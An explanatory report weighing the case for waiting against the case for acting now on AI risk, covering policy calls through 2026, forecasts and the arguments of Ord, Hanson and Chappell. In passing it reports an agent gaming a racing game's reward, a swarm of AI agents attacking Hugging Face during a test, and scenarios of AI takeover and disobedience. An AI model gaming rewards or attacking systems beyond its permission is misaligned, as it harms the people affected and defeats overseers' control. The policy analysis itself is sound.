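# Is action on AI risk urgent now? The case for waiting and the case against delay

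## The calls for action on AI risk and the doubt about them

Since 2023, AI researchers, campaigners and the heads of several AI companies have asked governments to act quickly on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Others doubt that haste would help, though many of them grant that the dangers could be real. The two sides disagree mostly about whether acting this year would achieve more than taking the same steps some years from now, when people will know more about the technology.

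Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. In 2023 most people knew these models as chatbots. By late 2026 they could also work as agents, which carry out long computer tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard because developers train a model by rewarding some results over others, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and the model can learn something close to the intended goal but wrong. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives a small example. Developers trained an agent to play a racing game by rewarding it for points, and the agent learned to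 go round in circles collecting points instead of racing.

Long-term AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes lasting, civilisation-scale harm, with human extinction as the extreme case. The harm could come from loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them; from misuse, such as building a biological weapon with a model's help; or from entrenched power, where a government or company uses AI to make its own rule permanent.

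### The calls, from 2023 to December 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the letter, the statement did not specify who should act or what they should do.

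No laboratory paused, but governments did take up the subject. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A second summit followed in Seoul in 2024. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, policymakers shifted their attention away from extinction and loss of control, a change that Brookings welcomed as "all to the good". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, partly blamed the people giving the warnings. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and that a backlash was bound to come.

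In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than before and gathered signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at virtually every mental task. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported it.

In 2026, more of the calls came from inside AI companies. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that disclosure rules were no longer enough and that governments should be able to block the release of an unsafe model, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the phrase in a September essay, which had more effect than any other call since the 2023 letter.

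Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which the companies call recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted training to continue, but with outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits that companies in democracies would agree among themselves, and then an understanding with authoritarian governments.

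Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said much the same within days. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta downplayed the danger.

By November, some warnings about AI gave a time frame of about a year. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, collected several warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, said Congress had "maybe a year" to act. On 21 November, protesters marched through London against the risk of human extinction from AI. The next day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that what humanity did over the coming year would matter greatly. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang's post but pointed out that Wang had proposed no action, neither a slowdown at Meta nor government intervention. His complaint is fair and applies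 to many of the calls made since 2023.

People who agree that action on AI risk is urgent disagree about what to do, and some of their proposals exclude one another. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and because the benefits are large. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, replied that laws are better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). In the first days of December, a new group called Irreplaceable opened a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

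### How governments answered

The September warnings won support abroad. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's account of that month's United Nations General Assembly, lists a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing". President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and his position mattered more than that of the 22 countries because most of the leading AI companies are American.

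Congress had passed no binding law on frontier AI. In mid-September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described American legislation as largely stalled at the end of November. Some states had already acted. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers to disclose their safety procedures, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws.

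The White House offered a voluntary accord, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump praised the companies for "self-policing". Hours before, he had promised never to "stifle" AI, which he expects to matter more than the industrial revolution did. His main reason was competition with China, which he described as a race with only one winner (Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*). The two countries had agreed a week earlier on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump saw little point in going further while the United States was ahead.

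His administration has done more than those remarks suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's "SI Force" (SI for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI) gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They add that a licensing bill now before the Senate, which would require approval before any advanced model is released, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Trump may therefore still hold up a particular model, even though he refuses to slow AI by law.

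In the midterm election of 3 November, Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice, and they read the result as something like a mandate to address AI policy. The poll is limited evidence of concern about extinction, because it combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills and local disruption. Even Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on pressing global problems and thinks action is very urgent, ranked AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports a poll on AI alone, in which 64% of Americans in September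 thought that AI had developed "too fast".

The new Congress sits from January 2027, and three bills on frontier AI are already in circulation. But Trump can veto any of them, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Based on the seats as counted, supporters would need every Democrat, plus as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### The two theses

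Behind the politics there are two opposed claims about timing.

The case for waiting is that no specific step now would reduce long-term AI risk, and that society learns about a technology gradually and corrects its mistakes as AI improves. If both points are right, action is not urgent, and people would do better to let knowledge build up and work on the risk later.

Opponents of delay argue that waiting leaves fewer options. Safety research and laws take years, and systems that are easy to study or restrain today may become harder to study or restrain. On this view, a step that would have worked in 2026 could fail in 2029, even if people know much more by then.

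The case for waiting and the case against delay both depend on more than how dangerous AI is, so a forecast of the danger, whether frightening or reassuring, cannot settle which is right. Someone who thinks the danger is enormous may still favour waiting because no useful action is available yet, while someone who thinks it is small may oppose delay because an easy precaution will soon stop being useful.

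However, arguments for waiting often rely on a forecast. In July 2025 Brookings advised policymakers to spend most of their time on nearer harms because there was "still plenty of time" to align superintelligence. It based this partly on the claim that there was no evidence AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That claim now looks weak. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The finding undermines the premise that the danger is far off, but a sceptic can still hold the two premises at the core of the case for waiting, which concern whether useful steps exist and how societies learn.

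Several people hold positions between the case for waiting and the case against delay. Amodei is the clearest example, since he applies the first to 2023 and the second to 2026. He thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and studying them for alignment was like learning human psychology from bacteria. By September 2026, he judged that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. The two judgments are consistent because they concern different years.

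Another compromise, proposed by an opinion writer in Observer, would let companies develop models as fast as they like and slow only their release, much as chemists may invent medicines freely but firms may not sell them without trials. The proposal is attractive for ordinary product safety, but it does less about loss of control, which can begin before a model is released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a check before release would not obviously have prevented that.

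### Who is to act

Since 2023, calls for immediate action on AI risk have addressed researchers, companies and legislators, often in the same paragraph. These groups' situations differ enough that a single answer to whether action is urgent may not suit all three.

What alignment researchers learn from today's models may not hold for later, stranger ones, in which case early work is wasted, however sincere the alarm. If it does hold, an early start may be very valuable because results build on one another.

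Companies can act within weeks. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without a new law requiring it. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The gap between his recommendation and his company's policy suggests that acting alone is difficult. A firm that slows down by itself may lose ground to competitors that do not, so how much it can usefully do depends on the others.

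Amodei observes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to something that transforms the world. That is a reason to begin early, but he also holds that a law drafted in 2023 or 2024, before anyone knew what form the risks would take, would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. The strictest of the three bills now in circulation would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Wiblin wants many people to draft legislation in advance, so that good text is ready if another incident on the scale of Hugging Face suddenly makes Congress willing to act.

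A person could therefore believe that alignment research in 2023 was premature, that companies should slow down this winter, and that Congress should have started writing its law two years ago.

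## What makes a problem urgent

A step is urgent to the extent that it loses value if people start it later. This definition applies to actions such as a law, a research programme or a halt in training, not to a danger by itself. Alignment research and legislation can differ in urgency because they take different amounts of time and depend on different knowledge.

People often confuse urgency with importance (how much is at stake), probability (how likely the harm is) and nearness (how soon it would come). In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 70%. Those probabilities are high, but a legislator could not tell from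 them whether to vote on a law this year or in 2030. To decide, she would need to know what the law would prevent and how long it would take to work.

Spent nuclear fuel is an important problem, though not a very urgent one. The fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, but engineers can keep it in steel and concrete casks for decades. A permanent underground store that opens in 2060 would do nearly all the good of one that opens in 2050.

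A distant danger can be more pressing than that. Suppose a coastal city expects the sea to come over its walls in about 2070, and a new barrier would take 35 years to plan, pay for and build. That is the barrier's lead time, the time between starting a step and its taking effect. The city has to start by 2035, so its window, the period in which it can start and still finish in time, is only about eight years long, although the flood is more than forty years off. If the flood might come as early as 2055, the city may have missed the window already.

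Suppose a volcano will erupt next month and nobody can stop it. Trying to prevent the eruption is not urgent, however near it is, but evacuating the town below is extremely urgent. Sceptics who say that no available step would reduce long-term AI risk are in effect claiming that AI is like this volcano and that nobody has yet found a way to evacuate.

### The cost of delay

The loss from delay is the expected value of starting a step now minus the expected value of starting it after a stated wait. The formula below divides this loss into parts. It was made for this report, and none of the authors discussed here uses it.

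Cost of delay = (extra probability that the step arrives too late) × (its benefit if in time) − (what is learned by waiting) − (growth of resources)

Delaying a step can raise the probability that it will come too late. The size of the increase depends on the step's lead time and on a forecast of when the danger will arrive. For this risk, only the increase counts toward urgency. If a step has a 60% chance of coming too late whether it starts today or in two years, waiting does not add to the risk, even though the risk is high.

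The benefit is the amount of harm the step would avert if it took effect in time. This term of the formula reflects the problem's importance. If the step would achieve nothing, the benefit is zero and delaying it does no harm, even when the danger is enormous.

What people learn by waiting is valuable to the extent that it improves the step. In objecting to a pause in 2023, Amodei in effect judged that this value was then very large. But waiting does not supply knowledge that people can gain only by taking the step, as is often the case in research.

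Resources grow as more money, more trained people, and better tools become available, including AI systems that can do part of the work. Someone who starts later can then do more. Both this term and the previous one count only when the later start is still in time.

If the last two terms are large enough, the cost of delay is negative and people should wait. Suppose a two-year wait lowers the chance of being in time from 80% to 60%. The later version of the step then has to be a third better than the earlier one to make up for the wait, since 80 is a third more than 60. The formula leaves out option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

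### Ord's case for broad timelines

To estimate the extra probability, planners need a forecast of when AI will become powerful enough to matter, and forecasters disagree by decades. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should prepare for a wide range of dates instead of trying to decide which forecaster is right.

He forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, such as AI that could double the rate of technological progress or could take over from humanity if it were misaligned. He picks this threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, as later work is likely to be seriously disrupted.

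He argues for a wide range partly because well-informed people disagree so much. In January 2025, Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, puts his median date for the full automation of remote work at 2045. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally capable people who disagree are almost certainly wrong.

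Many of these people also have wide forecasts themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development within about two years, has a reputation for expecting powerful AI soon. Ord reproduces his forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The most likely single year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Shortening this to "four years" would mislead people, because almost everyone would hear "between three and five years".

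The disagreement is a good reason to reject a narrow forecast, but it does not show how wide the forecast should be. Ord's forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to a hundred years away. That is his judgment, and someone could accept his whole argument and still choose a range half as wide.

Ord warns policymakers against two ways of misusing the uncertainty. One is to adopt whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. He thinks this is very unlikely to happen before the events arrive, when governments would have time only for blunt, hurried measures.

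Kokotajlo's revisions this year support Ord on this. In January, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that his forecast was now "around 2030". Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project answered that it should on average, but that the range could easily widen.

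Still, Ord's argument covers only uncertainty about when transformative AI will come. Much of the case for waiting rests on uncertainty about what to do, and people can learn a lot about that while the date remains just as uncertain, as Amodei did between 2023 and 2026.

Given the uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive, Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into planning for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more, but he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may hedge too much, to the point where they are betting on early arrival.

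Long timelines matter to him partly because they leave time for slow projects that might be very valuable, such as starting a research field, training students or rising through a government department. They also matter because the world would look very different by the end of them. By 2035, the leading companies could have changed, unemployment could be in double digits, and American export controls could have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own. Plans that fit today's companies and politicians too closely would then be of little use.

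His own example is writing a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have and may well be worth writing. Its urgency depends on how much of that 80% is lost with each year of delay, which by his forecast is only four or five percentage points.

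He adds that AI safety and governance will probably attract more people later, so one person's work adds more now. The growth of resources in the formula can therefore favour either waiting or acting early. A government planning a single large programme has a reason to wait, because the programme will be better staffed later, while a student deciding when to enter the field has a reason to hurry.

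### Slower forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that asked when most of the institute's panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

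Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, expect AGI much sooner. In June 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 of them put the first general AI system in February 2033, with a 25% chance by March 2029 and a 75% chance by June 2041. To count, the system must also have some robotic ability, which probably makes the forecast later.

Forecasts also indicate that the uncertainty shrinks slowly. In August 2025, the middle half of the forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) ran from November 2027 to December 2041, about 14 years. Ten months later it was about 12 years wide, so a government that had waited those ten months to learn the date would have learned very little.

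Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters have recently expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. But even if the slow forecasts are right, they do not show that people can safely wait. Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people who held them argued for starting at once because preparation could take that long. Many firm believers in long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. People now often use that forecast to argue against haste, although research fields and institutions still take years to build.

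### A four-year step, started in 2027 or 2029

Passing a law and setting up an agency able to enforce it might take four years, though the time varies a lot. If work starts in January 2027, the law takes effect in January 2031, and starting in January 2029 instead pushes that back to January 2033. The law is too late if powerful AI arrives before it takes effect.

Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term, with 28% by January 2029, 35% in the next four years, 13% in the four after that and 24% later. If the 35% is spread evenly over its term, half of it falls before January 2031. The early start then has about a 45% chance of being too late, compared with 63% for the late one.

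Ord's own forecast gives a 10% chance in about three years and 50% by 2038. A straight line from 10% in January 2029 to 50% in January 2038 gives 19% by January 2031 and 28% by January 2033. The 19% is close to his separate estimate of 1 in 5 within five years.

The Metaculus figures come from a straight line between the 25% point in March 2029 and the median in February 2033. For the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, the calculation takes the 25% chance by 2039, multiplies it by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, and spreads the resulting 20% evenly from January 2026 to January 2039.

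| Forecast | Too late if started January 2027 | Too late if started January 2029 | How much better the later step must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as reported by Ord | 45% | 63% | 47% |
| Metaculus | 36% | 49% | 25% |
| Ord | 19% | 28% | 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 8% | 11% | 3% |

The last column is the improvement, from learning and from extra resources together, that would exactly repay the two-year wait.

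Spreading the probability evenly across the years exaggerates the figures in the first row. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, so his chance for January 2031 must be at least 50%. That reduces the effect of the delay to at most 13 percentage points, and the necessary improvement to about 35%. In the last row, the true chance in the early years is probably lower than an even spread implies, since few of these experts expect AGI so soon.

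The rows also cover different events. Kokotajlo's threshold concerns what an AI system can do, while Ord looks for dramatic effects on the world, which could take longer. The surveyed experts predicted when most of their panel would agree that a commercial product had met a demanding standard. AI could become dangerous well before that, in which case the last row overstates how much time is left.

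Whether a 12% improvement in two years is plausible depends on the step. Governments and companies already know roughly how to hire outside auditors, so watching AI improve for two years would probably improve how they begin by less than 12%. But if Amodei is right about a pause in 2023, waiting three years made a pause far more than 12% better. Sharing a forecast is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreeing about urgency.

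A very near danger can make a slow step less urgent. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. If that were certain, a four-year step would be too late whether it started in 2027 or 2029, so the delay would make no difference. But a three-month step would be extremely urgent.

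People also have some control over the dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A successful slowdown would move the threshold later, so one benefit of a pause is that it gives every other step a better chance of being in time.

### Does a 1% risk make action urgent?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks the case for action does not need a detailed forecast. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, he argues that humanity will eventually develop superintelligence, and that nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away or that humanity would long survive it. He thinks reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He concludes that even a 1% chance of developing such a technology within a decade is a credible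 near-term risk that warrants urgent investigation and precautions.

The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, and the chance of disaster is some fraction of that. Chappell deliberately uses a low figure because he is addressing people who don't think AI safety is worth discussing at all. The argument works well against them, because even a small chance of losing everything is worth a serious effort to reduce.

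This shows that the problem is important, but not that it is urgent. If the 1% falls evenly over the decade, starting the four-year step in January 2027 has a 0.4% chance of being too late, and starting two years later raises that to 0.6%. Waiting is then the better choice if it makes the step just 0.2% better.

Enormous stakes increase both the harm of delay and the value of the small improvement it brings, so they do not outweigh that improvement. If the survival of humanity is at stake, losing 0.2 percentage points of the chance to protect it is terrible, but making the protection 0.2% better is worth about as much. The stakes do outweigh the expense of acting now, because the money that people save by postponing a step stays the same however large the danger. Someone who accepts Chappell's premises therefore cannot wait merely because acting now is expensive.

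His argument supports the urgency of investigation better than that of precautionary measures. If people can learn which precautions would work only by studying the problem, postponing the study also postpones that knowledge, which leaves little reason to wait. Some research would then be urgent even at low probabilities, provided that research on today's systems can produce the knowledge. The argument is also much stronger at higher probabilities, and 1% is only his minimum. On any of the forecasts in the table, a two-year delay matters far more.

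A commenter on the essay objected that the chance in any single decade is far below 1%, and that today's language models are not a step towards superintelligence. Chappell replied that superintelligence is disproportionately likely to arrive in a decade of surprising progress, when a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. That is a reasonable answer, and the forecasts above are all well over 1% for the next ten years.

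The commenter's other objection is more damaging because it would hold even if the 1% figure were right. He argued that nobody can research the safety of a technology that does not yet exist, and that most current safety work has no measurable effect on the risk. If so, the benefit in the formula is close to zero, and the work is not urgent, however high the probability or the stakes. Chappell answered that he did not know enough about AI safety research to comment.

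## The argument for waiting on safety research

The economist Robin Hanson has made a fuller version of that commenter's objection since the late 2000s, when he shared a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Hanson said that AI would be a big part of the world when it arrived and would at some point deserve a fair bit of effort, but he thought it was too early. He made the case again in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) and asked readers to show him what he was missing.

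His argument has five premises:

1. People will know more about the problems of AI later than they do now.
2. Money saved now will pay for more research later.
3. Useful work on controlling a system needs a concrete design to work on.
4. Problems will show themselves while there is still time to fix them.
5. Only unusually sudden progress would make AI an exception, and AI progress is not that sudden.

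If all five hold, nearly all safety research should wait. Hanson would still keep a few people working on the subject, because nobody can tell when to begin the rest without thinking about it. He said a hundred people would probably be enough, and even ten might be.

### Knowing more and having more to spend

People will know more later. In 2019 Hanson pointed out that nobody knew how advanced AI would be built, how it would fit into the economy or on what terms people would buy it. Much of that has become clearer since, mostly because companies built and sold the technology. But some knowledge, such as how a model behaves under a new kind of training, comes only from running experiments.

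The premise about money depends on compound interest. A fund that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 130-fold in a century, so a donor who expects AI in the 2120s has a strong reason to save. But the median date on Metaculus is only about six years away, and in that time the same fund grows by only a third.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice. A single funder controls all the money donors have set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can invest the money, spend it on safety research, or spend it on influence over whoever develops AI. Research and influence both raise the chance that AGI turns out well, with diminishing returns, and the model calculates the spending schedule that maximizes this chance.

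If safety is hard and the median date for AGI is 2030, the funder should spend about 35% of its capital a year in this decade. With a median of 2050, the figure drops to about 6%. Cook and Corlouer thought funders were then spending at most 3%, less than either figure. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule improves the chance of success by 39% when AGI is close and safety is moderately difficult, but by less than 2% when AGI is far off and safety is hard. The inputs are guesses, which Cook and Corlouer urge readers to replace with their own, and the model deals poorly with research that other people pay for. Still, it gives little support for saving money to spend later unless AGI is far off.

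Savings can also be lost. On 24 October 2022, Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, filed for bankruptcy 18 days later.

### Will trouble show itself in time?

Hanson expects AIs to harm people mainly through existing relations, such as those between employer and worker or rival armies, and he expects competition to limit the harm as it does today. He gives the example of an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But societies have long experience with managers and generals who stop obeying, and Hanson sees no reason to fear a coup by an AI more than one by humans. He would rely on liability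 and liability insurance to protect bystanders.

Insurance works for a car crash because the insurer is still there to pay afterward. No insurer could pay out after a successful coup, let alone human extinction, so this part of his answer covers accidents but not long-term AI risk.

A commenter in *Linkpost*, a 2022 forum discussion of Hanson's essay, objected that a gradual change can still end in loss of control. The commenter imagined Atlantis, an island with the technology of ancient Greece and cliffs so steep that nobody can land without permission. European traders arrive in 1500. The islanders' religion lets them use European technology but forbids them to understand it. This restriction represents people's inability to keep up with AI. The islanders bring in more and more Europeans as servants, craftsmen and managers, and by 1800 the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost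 the whole economy. The commenter argued that the islanders would be foolish to expect to remain in charge, even though the change was gradual and the Europeans began as servants.

Another participant, arguing Hanson's side, accepted that AIs could become powerful but doubted that they would naturally band together against people. The commenter had also compared AI's rise to humanity's mastery of horses. The participant replied that horses did not build humans or assign each one to serve a particular horse. The commenter answered that building the AIs helps people only if they solve alignment or limit what AIs can do.

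The Atlantis story assumes that the Europeans will act together, but whether AIs would do so is in dispute. The story does show that slow change alone doesn't guarantee safety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted as a swarm, which is some evidence that AIs can coordinate. But the attack also fits Hanson's expectation that trouble will first appear on a scale people can survive.

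### Sudden progress

Hanson allows an exception for a technology that arrives all at once. Yudkowsky feared that a single AI might go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful so fast that nobody could respond, a scenario known as "foom". People would have to act before it happened, and since they would not know when that would be, they would have to start immediately. Hanson called this reasoning perfectly plausible if one accepts the scenario.

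The strength of the argument for waiting depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, the share of progress that comes in a few large jumps instead of many small ones. Suppose people expect human-level AI in 200 years. If it could come in one jump in any year, the chance for next year is 1 in 200, which Hanson thought high enough to justify doing something. If progress is smooth, AI might come 10% sooner or later than expected, so it would still be at least about 180 years away. He argued from the history of innovation that smooth progress was much more likely.

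He was therefore puzzled that so many experts reject Yudkowsky's scenario and still consider work on AI risk terribly important now. But an early start can make sense even without a sudden jump. If a sea barrier takes 35 years to build, a city must start 35 years before the sea will come over its walls, even if it knows the exact date. Smooth progress in AI makes the date of danger easier to predict, but there is plenty of time only if that date is far away.

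### Nuclear safety in the year 1000

AI Impacts interviewers asked Hanson about the common argument that researchers should start early because they can build up a field, with trained people and shared knowledge, long before anyone knows exactly what AGI will look like. He asked them to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. A medieval field of nuclear safety would have been absurd, and Hanson said a field is worth building only shortly before people need it.

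He said that the time needed to build the field should roughly match the time until somebody needs it, and that being wrong by a factor of ten would be crazy. By his rule, if the field takes 20 years to build, people should begin about 20 years before somebody needs it.

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. He knew that AI researchers usually said 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted those estimates because researchers gave dates about twice as distant when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialty had come toward human-level ability in the past 20 years. If it had come a tenth of the way, the total would be 200 years. The method is sensible if the pace stays the same, but Hanson acknowledged that past experience would stop being relevant if the kinds of problems, tools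 and incentives changed.

He also said he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience in AI who thought the field was almost there. But in 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who has worked on neural networks since the 1970s, gives Congress about a year to act.

The interviewers then asked about research that assumes advanced AI will resemble current neural networks, such as work on how networks work internally, which might be useful if AI was 20 years away. Hanson had no objection to it on that assumption, so his case against early safety research rested largely on a forecast. He asked only how likely the assumption was, and how much of the attention people give to the future should go to such work.

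That forecast is now far from the others. If a field takes 20 years to build, Hanson's own rule implies that someone who accepts even the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 should start in about 2030, and that someone who accepts the Metaculus forecast should have started more than a decade ago.

Hanson restated his position in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI risk a popular subject, but put less emphasis on the century timescale. Judging from earlier transitions such as farming and industry, he expected the next one to last roughly a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal alignment problems. Those transitions are a very small sample for predicting the length of another. He also worried that regulation inspired by vague fears would stop AI progress rather than slow it, as he believes happened with nuclear power.

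Hanson has since turned mostly to other subjects. His blog *Overcoming Bias* had twelve posts between mid-September and late October 2026. Many were about how cultures drift, and only "Don't Other AIs" had AI in its title. He sees cultural drift and AI as connected. In 2019 he argued that human descendants could move as far from today's values as machines could, so people who fear such drift should worry about change in general rather than AI in particular.

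### The general theory of early and late work

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) asks when an hour of work on a distant danger does the most good. Ord's reason for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is close to Hanson's. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later find that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

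He sets four reasons for early work against this:

- **Changing course:** a movement that is heading in the wrong direction loses less if it turns early.
- **Self-improvement:** training pays off for longer if it comes at the start of a career.
- **Growth:** money earns interest and supporters recruit others, so one early hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** some research has to happen in stages, as a skyscraper has to go up one floor at a time, and extra people cannot make up for a late start.

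Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years. He concluded that people should first build up money, skills and supporters, which remain useful whatever the danger turns out to be, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

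This is partly an argument for waiting, but only for delaying the research itself. A reader of Ord's essay replied that research is hard to separate from building the field, because interesting research attracts people who want to do more of it, whereas talking about research brings in people who like to talk. The reader added that trying something concrete teaches people things that theorising never would. Ord had already accepted part of this, saying that early research could win a field the academic respectability and recruits it needs.

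He based his advice on surveys that estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, and he recommended about ten years of preparation before shifting the emphasis to direct research. Those ten years ended in 2024, so by his schedule the emphasis should now be on direct research.

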